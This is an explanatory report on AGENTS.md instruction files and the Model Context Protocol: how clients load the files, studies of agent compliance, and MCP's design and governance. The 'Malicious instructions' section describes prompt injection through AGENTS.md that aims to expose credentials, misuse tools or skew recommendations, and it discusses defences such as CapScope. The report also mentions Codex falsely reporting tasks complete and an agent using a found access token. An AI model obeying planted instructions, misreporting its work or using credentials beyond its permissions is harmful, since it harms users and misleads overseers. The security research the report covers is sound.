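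Anthropic closed the request as completed on 17 August without adding direct support. It relied instead on a workaround: developers create a CLAUDE.md file with one line that imports AGENTS.md. About a week later Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, complained that Claude Code's requirement for its own file caused "split-brain" in teams that used different clients. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes notes on developer tools, reported the complaint and noted that the workaround still required an extra file in each repository.

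Anthropic's changelog dates Claude Code's direct support for AGENTS.md to 18 September 2026, but at first it didn't work for everyone. Szypowicz (2026), in *Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only when telemetry is on*, traced the problem to a feature flag, a switch that Anthropic controlled from its servers. If a user had turned off telemetry, the reporting of usage data to Anthropic, the client couldn't fetch the flag and skipped the file without a warning. Szypowicz tested this by putting an AGENTS.md file with a secret word in an otherwise empty folder and asking Claude Code for the word.

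On 23 September, the day Szypowicz published the findings, Anthropic extended support to these users and to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. But for five days a setting on Anthropic's servers had determined whether Claude Code would load a file on the user's own computer, and the format's move to a neutral foundation had no effect on that.

Claude Code still gives priority to CLAUDE.md. By default, it ignores a project's AGENTS.md files if it finds a CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md file in the current folder or any folder above it. The user's personal CLAUDE.md, which applies to all projects, doesn't count. CLAUDE.local.md holds one developer's private preferences for a project. A developer who adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md therefore stops their own copy of Claude Code from loading the team's instructions, unless they change a setting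 so that it loads both.

### What a shared name leaves open

Because AGENTS.md has a standard name and location, a team can maintain one file, and a new client can use guidance that thousands of projects have already written. The client's developer still has to decide when to load each file, how much of it to include and where to put it in the prompt.

In *Spring AI + AGENTS.md Repository Steward*, Carter (2026), a volunteer ambassador for the AAIF, describes making some of these decisions while writing a loader for Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications in Java. The idea had seemed simple, but Carter had to work out which instructions took precedence, what safety limits to set and how developers could see what the loader was doing.

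Codex and Claude Code handle nested files differently. According to Augment Code, Codex starts with the root file and adds those in each folder down to the one it is working in. It stops when the total reaches a limit, by default 32 KiB (about 32,000 characters of plain English). The most specific file should take precedence, but it loads last, so long instructions at the root can leave no room for it. Claude Code also starts with the files in the current folder and those above it, but it loads a subfolder's file later, when the model opens a file there.

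The two clients also handle AGENTS.override.md differently. Codex loads it in place of the AGENTS.md file beside it, while Claude Code ignores it. If a repository contains both files, the clients give their models different instructions. Kearns advises teams with nested files to test each client they use.

Even the rule that the nearest file takes precedence depends on the model to follow it. Codex joins the files together without removing the instructions that a nearer file contradicts, so the model receives both versions and has to favour the later one. Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions in CLAUDE.md files.

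The same is true of the rule that the user's request overrides the file. In Codex, both have the user role, so the role doesn't rank one above the other. Claude Code puts text from CLAUDE.md in a user message or, with some models, in a separate system message, which has higher priority, according to Anthropic's glossary. With those models, the role could give the file priority over the user's request.

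Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objects to the format altogether. Sarajčić argues that a shared file name doesn't make tools interpret the file the same way, and that different agents in one repository shouldn't receive the same instructions anyway. For example, an agent that reviews code should stay independent of the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Sarajčić was writing for Kogen, a product that gives each type of agent separate instructions, and so has a commercial interest in this view.

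The limit raised in the objection is real, because nested files divide instructions by folder and not by the agent's job. This matters most for instructions about how to approach the work, since a fact such as the correct build command is useful to both the agent that writes the code and the one that reviews it.

A fuller standard could set a common size limit, specify the loading order and let authors address instructions to particular types of agent. Developers could then test whether a client followed the standard. But each added rule would mean more work for the client's maker, and the lack of such work probably helped AGENTS.md spread so quickly. More rules could make clients load the same text, but different models might still follow it differently.

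## What AGENTS.md files change in agents' behaviour

In 2026, several research groups tested the instruction files AGENTS.md and Claude Code's CLAUDE.md by giving agents the same tasks with and without them. The files clearly change how agents work, but the groups that checked whether the code was correct found no reliable improvement. The results conflict on whether the files save time and money.

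### Success and cost across four agents

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of how instruction files affect agents' success and cost. The researchers used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an established collection based on popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file written by its developers, so the researchers also built CTXBench, which has 138 tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects with such files. Each task is to fix a bug or add a feature, and the agent succeeds if its code passes all the tests.

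The four agents were Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each agent tried every task once without a file and once with a file that a model had generated from the repository. On CTXBench, it also tried each task with the developers' own file.

| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Change in success | Extra steps per task | Extra cost |
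|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 2.45 | 20% |
| A model | CTXBench | −2% | 3.92 | 23% |
| The project's developers | CTXBench | +2.4% | 3.34 | About 19% |

A step is one action, such as running a command or editing a file. None of the changes in success is statistically significant, so chance could easily explain them. However, the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that instruction files tend to reduce success, but the revised version omits that conclusion.

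The extra cost came from agents doing what the files asked. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched and read more of the code. GPT-5.2 produced about 20% more reasoning tokens with the developers' files. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process, and a model produces reasoning tokens while working out what to do.)

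Many of the files include an overview of the project's folders, meant to help agents find their way around. To test this, Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps each agent took before it first opened or edited a file that the real fix had changed. The overviews did not meaningfully reduce that number. The researchers advise developers to leave out model-written files for now and to include only instructions that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the repository.

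These results only cover whether the code works, and teams write instruction files for other reasons too. For example, a team may want its agents to use uv even if the code would pass the same tests with another tool. The tasks were all in Python, which models handle well, so a file might help more with an unusual language or set of tools.

### A smaller test with repeated runs

In July 2026, Khatri's *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5 on tasks from three Python projects. Codex attempted 17 tasks, and Claude Code attempted 15 of those. Each agent tried each task three times under each of three conditions: no file, the full text of AGENTS.md in its prompt, and a set of reference pages it could choose to open. This gave 288 usable runs.

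Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs with no file and 55.6% with the full text, while Codex passed 58.8% and 56.9%. Neither the full text nor the reference pages made a significant difference, but the study could easily have missed a real effect. Khatri calculates that a study of 17 tasks would detect even a 30-point difference only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks.

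Khatri also looked at runs that had failed only a few tests, where one more piece of information seemed most likely to help. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri concludes that the agents lacked programming skill rather than knowledge of the project. When Khatri reran two of these tasks, adding the real AGENTS.md file did not turn consistent failure into success for either agent.

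One AGENTS.md file did save Claude Code time. It belongs to opshin, a compiler, and includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per attempt and took 2,689 seconds. With it, the averages fell to 2.44 runs and 2,066 seconds. Codex was no faster with the file. The pattern is based on five tasks, and Khatri noticed it only after collecting the data.

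### Two studies that found savings

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on speed and token use in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They chose 124 small code changes that developers had made in ten repositories, restored each repository to its state before the change, and had Codex attempt the change with and without the project's AGENTS.md. With the file, the median time fell from 98.57 to 70.34 seconds (28.64%), and median output tokens, the text the model generates, fell by 16.58%.

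The total number of tokens hardly changed, with the median rising by 1.29%. Nearly all the tokens were input, such as instructions and the contents of files. The researchers checked 50 of the results to make sure that the agent had made a serious attempt, but they did not test whether the code was correct.

In July, the AAIF published its own experiment, *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026). Griffiths made two copies of a VS Code extension's repository and added a 12-line AGENTS.md to one. GitHub Copilot's command-line client attempted two tasks in each copy. After a single run of the harder task, the file appeared to make the agent 44% slower and 41% more expensive.

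Griffiths then ran each task five times per copy and compared the medians, and the result reversed. The file reduced the time by 27% and the cost by 24% on a loosely described task, and both by 9 to 10% on a harder task that required changes to two files. In two of the five runs without AGENTS.md, the agent wasted time re-exploring the project or building a production version that nobody had asked for, which didn't happen in any of the runs with the file.

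### Why the efficiency results differ

In *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md*, Osmani blames the quality of the files. Many clients generate an instruction file with the `/init` command, and Osmani argues that the result repeats what an agent could learn from the code. Lulla and colleagues used files that developers had written and maintained. This explains part of the difference, but the developers' files in Gloaguen and colleagues' study also raised costs by about 19%.

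Both studies tested Codex, although Khatri suggests that Lulla and colleagues tested Codex and Gloaguen and colleagues tested Claude models. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex, with two models. With one of them, GPT-5.2, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $0.38 to $0.54, though with a wide margin of error. Lulla and colleagues found that the files saved time when Codex used a closely related model.

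The choice of measure probably matters more. Lulla and colleagues found savings in time and output tokens, while Gloaguen and colleagues counted steps and money. An agent can finish sooner without costing less, because the customer also pays for input tokens. A faster run also saves nothing if its code doesn't work, and Lulla and colleagues can't say how often that happened.

The repositories differed too. Lulla and colleagues chose projects whose files described the project's conventions and structure, and changes of at most 100 lines. The average saving depends on how many projects in a sample have something like opshin's slow tests. In another of Khatri's projects, which had fast tests, Claude Code took 82 seconds longer with the file.

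Griffiths found that a single run is a poor measure of an agent's performance on one task. Chance differences tend to cancel out over 138 tasks, so Gloaguen and colleagues could run each one once. Griffiths's repeated runs give a better estimate for two tasks in one repository but little evidence about other repositories, and Griffiths calls the experiment "one data point".

### How often agents obey

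An agent can follow an instruction without producing better code. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (2026) therefore introduces 121 tasks with separate checks for whether the code works and whether it follows the project's rules. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 98.2% of the projects with agent instructions include at least one such rule.

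In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents obeyed a rule that a program could check. They added a line to the instruction files for 86 CTXBench tasks, telling the agent to put a particular comment in every Python function it wrote or changed. They worded the line in four ways: as a direct order, as an order with a reason, as a condition ("if you add or modify...") and as a prohibition ("never add or modify... without..."). They counted a run as a success only if every such function had the comment.

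| Client and model | Direct order | Order with a reason | Condition | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| Qwen Code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The best wording for one agent was not always the best for another. Giving a reason helped gpt-oss-120b but hurt Sonnet 5. The researchers tried only one sentence of each type, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences.

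The layout of the file seems to matter less. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) tested a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, varying the file's length from 25 to 500 lines, moving the rule around within it, splitting the guidance across several files, and adding a contradictory instruction. None of these changes detectably affected whether the agent followed the rule. But compliance tended to fall during a session, with the odds of the agent including the comment dropping by about 5.6% for each additional function it wrote.

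Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, studied 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made to real projects in 268 repositories. They used a model to turn instructions into small programs that checked whether a change complied. Of the 2,053 instructions they could check, agents followed 54.4% every time and never followed 37.3%. Average compliance was 59.8%.

These figures are rough. Half of the instructions had three or fewer relevant changes to check, and only 71.3% of a sample of the checking programs correctly represented their instruction. The study also didn't compare the results with those of agents working without the files. An agent that already names its tests the way a project's instructions require will therefore appear to obey an instruction that had no effect on it.

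Agents are much worse at obeying rules that require them to stop. For *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) collected 106 tasks from 49 open-source projects with rules about AI-written contributions. Some projects banned these contributions, while others required contributors to disclose AI use, run certain checks or leave a step to a person. Many of these rules were in a contributor guide or a separate policy, and agents opened the relevant file in only 12 of 347 runs.

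The researchers then quoted the rule in AGENTS.md, which the clients load automatically. This raised the disclosure rate from 37% to 77% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and from 17% to 60% for Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Quoting a ban had almost no effect. Three of the four agents never declined the work, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, declined in three of 30 runs.

That result is partly consistent with AGENTS.md's own rules, which give a user's request for a contribution priority over a ban in the project's file. Maintainers therefore can't rely on AGENTS.md to keep out AI-written code.

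### When obeying makes the result worse

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file of rules for writing secure, reliable code. The agents worked through small projects that Dhuri had built, each with tests that they couldn't see. Codex passed 99.0% of these tests without the file but only 67.7% with it. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

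Two of the rules could conflict. One required the agent to implement exactly what the task specified. The other required an idempotency key for any operation a caller might repeat, such as a payment. This key is a label that lets a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Codex added the key requirement to operations where the task hadn't mentioned it. The hidden tests sent requests without a key, so Codex's code rejected them.

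Dhuri had not planned this conflict and accepts that Codex's reading of the file was defensible. Codex also wrote its own tests, which its code passed. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, Codex reported that the task was complete even though its code failed more than half of the hidden tests.

Instructions can also become outdated. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a line telling agents to use a certain function for progress messages. If the developers later switch to another function but leave the line unchanged, an agent may follow the line instead of the newer code.

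### Whether different clients behave more alike

OpenAI hoped that shared conventions would make agent development more predictable, and Griffiths describes AGENTS.md as part of the promise of a standard that "works the same way" whichever company built the tool. Testing this would require running the same tasks in several clients, with and without the file, and measuring how similar the clients' choices were. No published study appears to have done this, and Griffiths used only one client.

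Some of the existing data allow a partial comparison. These are the shares of hidden tests that each agent passed in Dhuri's experiment, which also included a neutral file with no checkable rules:

| Client | No file | Neutral file | Rules file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 98.5% | 95.0% | 97.2% |
| Codex | 99.0% | 100.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini CLI | 96.0% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| OpenCode with a DeepSeek model | 99.1% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

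The gap between the best and worst scores grew from about three points without a file to about 30 when the agents all had the same rules file. Nearly all of the 30-point gap comes from how one agent interpreted one line, and each agent did each task only once.

Disclosure followed the same pattern in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Before the researchers quoted the rule in AGENTS.md, the four agents disclosed the use of AI in 17% to 40% of runs. Afterwards the range widened to 20% to 77%, because three agents disclosed much more often and the DeepSeek agent did not. A shared instruction can therefore change most agents' behaviour as intended while increasing the differences between them.

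When a file states plain facts about a project, it probably makes different agents behave more alike. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents almost never used uv unless a file mentioned it, so naming the tool probably led different agents to the same choice. Agents can differ more when they must decide whether a rule applies.

The client's effect is also hard to separate from the model's. In the study by Tsuchida and colleagues, Claude Code obeyed the prohibition in 70.7% of runs with Opus 5 and 17.3% with Sonnet 5. A team that switched models but kept the same client and AGENTS.md file could therefore see very different behaviour. To isolate the client's effect, researchers would have to run the same model in several clients.

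A more modest aim of AGENTS.md is to spare teams from keeping several copies of the same guidance consistent. That problem is real but may be smaller than it sounds. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files keep more than one format. Among 386 pairs of sections on the same subject, 16.1% gave divergent guidance, but none directly contradicted each other.

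### Malicious instructions

Because clients load AGENTS.md automatically, anyone who can edit a repository can instruct the agents that work in it. That includes a project's staff, an outsider whose contribution passes review, and someone who has broken into a developer's account. Developers also copy instruction files that strangers have published online. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

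Clients give the file considerable authority. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* documents that Claude Code introduces CLAUDE.md with a message that includes the words "you MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex labels the contents of AGENTS.md as instructions. The project's code, by contrast, reaches the model only as the output of a tool call. All else equal, the model is therefore more likely to follow a malicious line in the instruction file than the same line in a source file.

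In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a file already contains harmful text. They gave Claude Code and Codex, each with two models, ordinary tasks in a fictional software engineer's workspace. Each planted text was meant to expose a private credential, make the agent use a tool without authorisation, or steer its recommendations towards a brand.

The attacks could succeed and keep affecting later sessions, because the client loaded the same file again. Success varied substantially with the model and the attacker's aim. The researchers put each type of attack in a different file, so their results don't show which aim is the most dangerous. They also found that the agents were hard to trick into adding harmful text to their own instruction files, so an attacker would usually need another way to get it there.

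In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) measured how often agents carried out a planted instruction during five code-repair tasks. They hid the instructions in five places, including AGENTS.md. Under three conventional ways of managing permissions, agents carried out the harmful action in 33 to 47 of 75 runs (44% to 63%). These totals cover all five places, not AGENTS.md alone.

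### Defences

Developers can train models to distrust suspicious text or have a second model look for it. Bouras and colleagues point out that both methods depend on guessing whether text is an attack. This is especially hard with AGENTS.md, because its legitimate contents are also instructions that the user may never have read.

Their own system, CapScope, limits what an agent can do even if an attack deceives the model. Before the agent reads any of the project's files, a separate model call uses the user's request and a list of file names to predict which files and commands the task will need. The client then fixes these permissions and stores them where the agent can't change them. If the agent passes part of the work to another agent, the second one gets only the permissions for that part. The client checks every tool call against the permissions.

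With CapScope, the harmful action took place in three of 75 runs. The agents completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other systems, so the protection had little effect on repairs in this small test. CapScope's main weakness is that an attacker can still misuse any permission the agent needs. For example, an agent that has to edit a source file could follow a planted instruction to add a flaw to that file.

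A project might also try to use AGENTS.md as a defence by listing things agents must not do. Dhuri tested this with three agents and put a filter in front of a simulated service to block forbidden requests. The agents attempted such requests in three of 45 runs without the rules file and two of 45 with it, which is too few to show a difference. The filter blocked all of them. Because of a mistake in the script, Dhuri never ran the rules file without the filter, so can't say how well the file would have worked alone.

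One of Dhuri's results suggests that written rules may help. In all five runs of one test without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the repository. With a rule against using such credentials, it tried to do so in one of five runs, and the filter blocked the attempt. Griffiths likewise recommends leaving enforcement to automated checks, restricted environments and branch protection, which can stop people from changing a project's main copy without review. Such review also protects AGENTS.md itself.

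The AGENTS.md format has no rule that a client should check who wrote a file or ask the user before loading one that has changed. The user's request takes priority over the file, but this helps only when the two conflict, and a planted instruction can involve something the user never mentioned.

The rule that the nearest file takes precedence may help an attacker. If a project lets a contractor change one subfolder without further review, the contractor could add an AGENTS.md file there that overrides the project's main instructions for all work in that folder. The format ranks the two files only by location, not by trustworthiness, so any further protection depends on the project's review process and the client.

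## The Model Context Protocol and who decides its changes

An AGENTS.md file affects how an agent works inside a project, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) affects which outside systems the agent can use. MCP defines the messages between a client and an MCP server. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the version of 28 July 2026 is the protocol's fifth.

Most developers use software development kits (SDKs), which are libraries for particular programming languages, instead of writing MCP messages by hand. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), SDK downloads had passed 400 million a month, a fourfold increase in 2026. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) put the figure close to half a billion. Automated systems often download the same library many times, so there are far fewer developers than downloads.

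### One tool call, step by step

Consider again the online shop whose agent has to report a fault in another company's address-lookup service. The client first sends the supplier's server a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description and a schema that defines the arguments the tool accepts:

```json
{
  "name": "create_ticket",
  "description": "Report a fault to the support team.",
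  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "summary": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["summary"]
  }
}
```

The client adds this entry to the tools in the model's prompt. The model has little besides the supplier's description to help it decide whether the tool fits the task. If it chooses the tool, it produces a tool call with a summary of the fault, and the client turns that into a request:

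```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: create_ticket
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "create_ticket",
   "arguments": {"summary": "The service rejects valid postcodes."},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {"name": "shop-agent", "version": "1.0"},
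     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {"elicitation": {}}
   }}}
```

The lines at the top repeat the operation and the tool's name so a gateway can route or refuse the request without reading the rest. If they don't match the body, the server rejects the request. The `_meta` section gives the protocol version, the client's name and the optional features the client supports. Here, "elicitation" means the client can pass a question from the server to the user.

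The server creates the ticket and returns a result:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
 "result": {
   "resultType": "complete",
   "content": [{"type": "text", "text": "Created ticket T-482."}],
   "structuredContent": {"ticket_id": "T-482"}
 }}
```

The client appends the result to the prompt. The model can then tell the developer the ticket number or use it in another call.

If the supplier wants the user to confirm something first, such as sharing an account number, the server returns an `input_required` result containing the question. The client asks the user and resends the original call with the answer. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this to warn users about the cost of a new project or about a query that would delete data. Since July 2026, a server may send such questions only while handling a request from the client.

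Some servers run on the user's computer instead. The client starts the server as an ordinary program and exchanges the same kinds of messages with it directly rather than over HTTP.

### How the client gets permission

Before it can create a ticket, the client usually needs the user's permission to act on the supplier's system. With OAuth, the process works like this:

1. The client identifies itself to the supplier's authorisation server, the service that handles logins.
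2. The user logs in and approves the access.
3. The authorisation server gives the client a temporary code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client includes the token in each request, and the MCP server checks it every time.

Developers who use OAuth normally register an application with each service in advance, but MCP clients often connect to servers whose operators have never heard of them. Nalley recounts that Paul Carleton of Anthropic warned in October 2025 that attackers could exploit this to trick users into granting access.

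The July 2026 revision addresses a related attack, in which a client that deals with many services sends one service's code to another. Before step 4, the client must now check the name of the authorisation server that issued the code. However, the specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their name, and clients may still accept a response without it. The maintainers expect a later version to require clients to reject such responses.

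### What the protocol leaves to the client

MCP defines how a client describes a tool call, sends it and learns whether it succeeded. The client's maker decides which tools to include in the prompt and when to ask the user for approval. MCP requires user consent, but one client might ask before every call and another only when the user first connects a server, and both could send valid MCP messages.

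A server can label its tools, for example as read-only or destructive, to help the client decide whether to ask the user before running them. A client might run read-only tools without asking. But the server's author writes the labels, so a malicious author could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The Model Context Protocol project calls the labels "hints". By March 2026, contributors had made five proposals for new labels.

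Servers can also supply general instructions for using their tools. *Make MCP Stateless* (Hefner and Roth, 2025) suggests that a client might put these in the system prompt. MCP does not require this, and a client that does it gives another company's text the highest priority in the prompt.

In large companies, repeated requests for consent themselves became a problem. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, stable since June 2026, lets an organisation approve MCP servers centrally and gives employees access to all of them through one login. Its adopters include Anthropic, Microsoft and the login company Okta. The employer decides which servers an employee's agent can reach, but the client still determines whether the employee has to approve individual calls.

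### How a change becomes part of MCP

A Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) is the formal document for proposing a change to MCP. Contributors must write one for any change that alters the message format, breaks existing products or has several plausible designs. They can make smaller corrections through an ordinary pull request, a proposed edit on GitHub.

A SEP needs a sponsor among the maintainers, and the Core Maintainers vote on it at meetings held every two weeks. Since the July 2026 revision, a new protocol feature can't become final until the project's conformance suite includes a test for it.

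Contributors now submit SEPs as pull requests too, and only Members can open pull requests on the specification. To become a Member, a person needs two to three months of active participation and the support of one Core or Lead Maintainer, or of two existing Members or Maintainers from different organisations. A newcomer therefore appears to need a Member's help to submit a proposal formally.

Above the Members are three levels of maintainer:

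- Maintainers look after one area, such as an SDK, and must have been Members for at least six months.
- Core Maintainers steer the specification and normally need another six months' experience as Maintainers.
- Lead Maintainers hold their posts for life, can veto any decision, and appoint and remove Core Maintainers.

An engineer assigned to MCP by a company today would normally need at least 14 months to become a Core Maintainer. The Lead Maintainers can appoint someone directly, but exceptions to the minimum times require a written explanation.

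### What the donation changed

Most of this hierarchy existed before the donation. *Model Context Protocol Governance* (Soria Parra, 2025) set it out in July 2025 and described it as "effectively how the project decisions are made today". The two Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, already had the veto and the power to choose Core Maintainers.

MCP had no written procedure for changing these rules or replacing a Lead Maintainer. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) proposed one on 5 December 2025, four days before Anthropic donated the protocol. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it in a recorded vote. If one Lead Maintainer leaves, the other chooses the successor.

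Soria Parra considered letting any maintainer propose amendments, but thought this could make the governance unstable. He also rejected an open election for Lead Maintainers as slow and disruptive. The proposal allows at least five days for comments, on the grounds that this covers one meeting of the Core Maintainers, but they meet every two weeks, so a five-day period will often fall between meetings.

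The donation added the Linux Foundation's LF Projects as an outside check. LF Projects can refuse an amendment, but the governance document gives it no power to propose one. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the maintainer hierarchy, the SEP process and the pace of decisions among the things that stayed the same.

### Who the maintainers work for

Soria Parra announced on 8 April 2026 that Den Delimarsky, another Anthropic employee, would become the second Lead Maintainer. Delimarsky, formerly of Microsoft, had worked on MCP's authorisation rules and led the November 2025 release. Spahr-Summers now has emeritus status, which carries no powers.

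Model Context Protocol's governance document contains the current roster. The employers in the table come from Nalley's post, Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) and the project's other announcements in 2026.

| Maintainer | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
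| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |

Lead Maintainers can vote on amendments because they belong to the Core Maintainer group and, under the Model Context Protocol's rules for contributors, have every Core Maintainer privilege. The group therefore has eight voters, and an amendment needs two-thirds of them, which rounds up to six votes.

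To pass an amendment, Anthropic's four employees would need two votes from people at other companies, and any three members could block it. If the Lead Maintainers didn't count, an amendment would need four of six votes. Anthropic would then have two voters and would still need two more votes.

This protection is limited because the Lead Maintainers can change who votes. If they appointed four more Anthropic employees, Anthropic's employees would have eight of 12 votes, exactly the number needed to pass an amendment. If they instead removed two of the four people from other companies, Anthropic's four votes would be enough in a group of six.

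The project's rules discourage both moves. They call for a small group that reflects the breadth of MCP's users, and list misconduct and long inactivity as grounds for removing someone from a role. LF Projects could also refuse the amendment. In practice, the Lead Maintainers have brought in more outsiders. Three of the four Core Maintainers who joined in 2026 work for other companies.

Anthropic's employees have more power to block changes than to make them. Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic, and either can veto a change to the specification or its governance. They can also act alone under the rules for contributors, but are meant to step in only when a governance decision is contested or the Core Maintainers can't agree.

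The project replies that people serve as individuals and that no company has a reserved seat. Soria Parra said one reason for this rule was to prevent "capture by any single organization." The rule does limit Anthropic's power, because the company couldn't replace a Lead Maintainer who left for a competitor.

However, the rule doesn't limit how many maintainers one company can employ. The project expects maintainers to put its interests above their employer's, but this is hard to check. A Core Maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group can't share an employer with either side. The veto has no similar restriction, although the project expects Lead Maintainers to explain their reasoning in public.

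### MCP Apps

MCP Apps lets a tool return an interactive display, such as a form or a chart, instead of plain text. The shop's supplier could use it to show a fault-report form inside the conversation.

The tool's description includes the address of a template on the MCP server. The client fetches the template, a small web page, and displays it in a restricted frame. If the user presses a button that calls another tool, the request goes through the client, which can log it, block it or ask for approval.

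#### Who proposed it

Ido Salomon and Liad Yosef had built an open-source project called MCP-UI to show that such displays could work. Its users included Shopify, Postman and Hugging Face. OpenAI had separately released an Apps SDK, which also used MCP, for interactive apps inside ChatGPT. The two had different conventions, so developers risked having to build a separate display for each client.

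On 21 November 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) project published a proposal by Salomon, Yosef and Core Maintainers at OpenAI and Anthropic for a shared standard. The proposal became MCP's first official extension on 26 January 2026.

Nalley wrote that MCP's move to the AAIF made the collaboration between OpenAI and Anthropic possible. But the companies published their joint proposal 18 days before the donation, so the dates don't support this as a full explanation. Plans for a neutral foundation may have encouraged them, but OpenAI already had a Core Maintainer while Anthropic still owned the project.

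#### Objections and adaptation

The project's announcements don't mention any company or maintainer who opposed MCP Apps, but members of the working group pressed for changes to the balance between flexibility and security. The first version supports only HTML pages and leaves other content for later, such as pages from external web addresses and displays made with a device's native components.

MCP Apps is optional, so it didn't break existing products. Under the proposal, server developers should provide a text version for clients that can't show the display. To support MCP Apps, client makers had to build the restricted frame and the connection to it. Developers who had used MCP-UI or OpenAI's SDK could move to the new format gradually.

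Claude, goose and a preview version of VS Code supported MCP Apps at launch, and ChatGPT followed that week. By April, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Apps* (2026), OpenAI had made MCP Apps the standard way for outside developers to build interactive experiences in ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore influenced the standard and then applied it to its own platform, although Anthropic employed the people who made the project's final decisions.

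The extension also gives server developers a new way to influence the model. In its launch announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained that an app can "quietly update the model's context for later". This is useful when a user selects an option the model needs to know about. It also lets text from the server enter the prompt without appearing in the conversation. The specification gives clients ways to inspect these messages, but the client's maker chooses whether to do so.

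### Why the July 2026 revision removed sessions

The revision of 28 July 2026 affected far more products. In the previous version, the client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and the features each supported. A remote server could then issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request.

This caused problems for services that ran on several machines. Later requests had to reach the machine that had the session's data, or all the machines had to share a store of session data. The new version removes both the handshake and the session, which makes the protocol "stateless". Each request contains the information needed to process it, so any machine can handle it.

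Sessions had also become unreliable for storing an agent's work. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of a shopping basket linked to a session. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so the basket would disappear before the agent could add a second item. Many desktop clients kept one session for as long as the application was open, so separate conversations could share a basket.

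In the new version, the server creates a basket and returns an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes the identifier in later calls to add items or check out. Several agents can then share a basket while each uses its own web browser. With sessions, agents had to share both the basket and the browser, or neither.

The change can also reduce traffic. Previously, a server could offer different tools in each session, so a client had to request the list every time. If an agent started 20 helpers and each used five servers, the client might make 100 requests for tool lists. Now it can make five and share the results among the helpers.

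#### Who proposed it and what they rejected

Jonathan Hefner and Mark Roth proposed a stateless protocol in June 2025, and Van Gent of Google sponsored the proposal. Releasebot's *Model Context Protocol Release Notes* quotes the project's description of it as an "actively-debated proposal".

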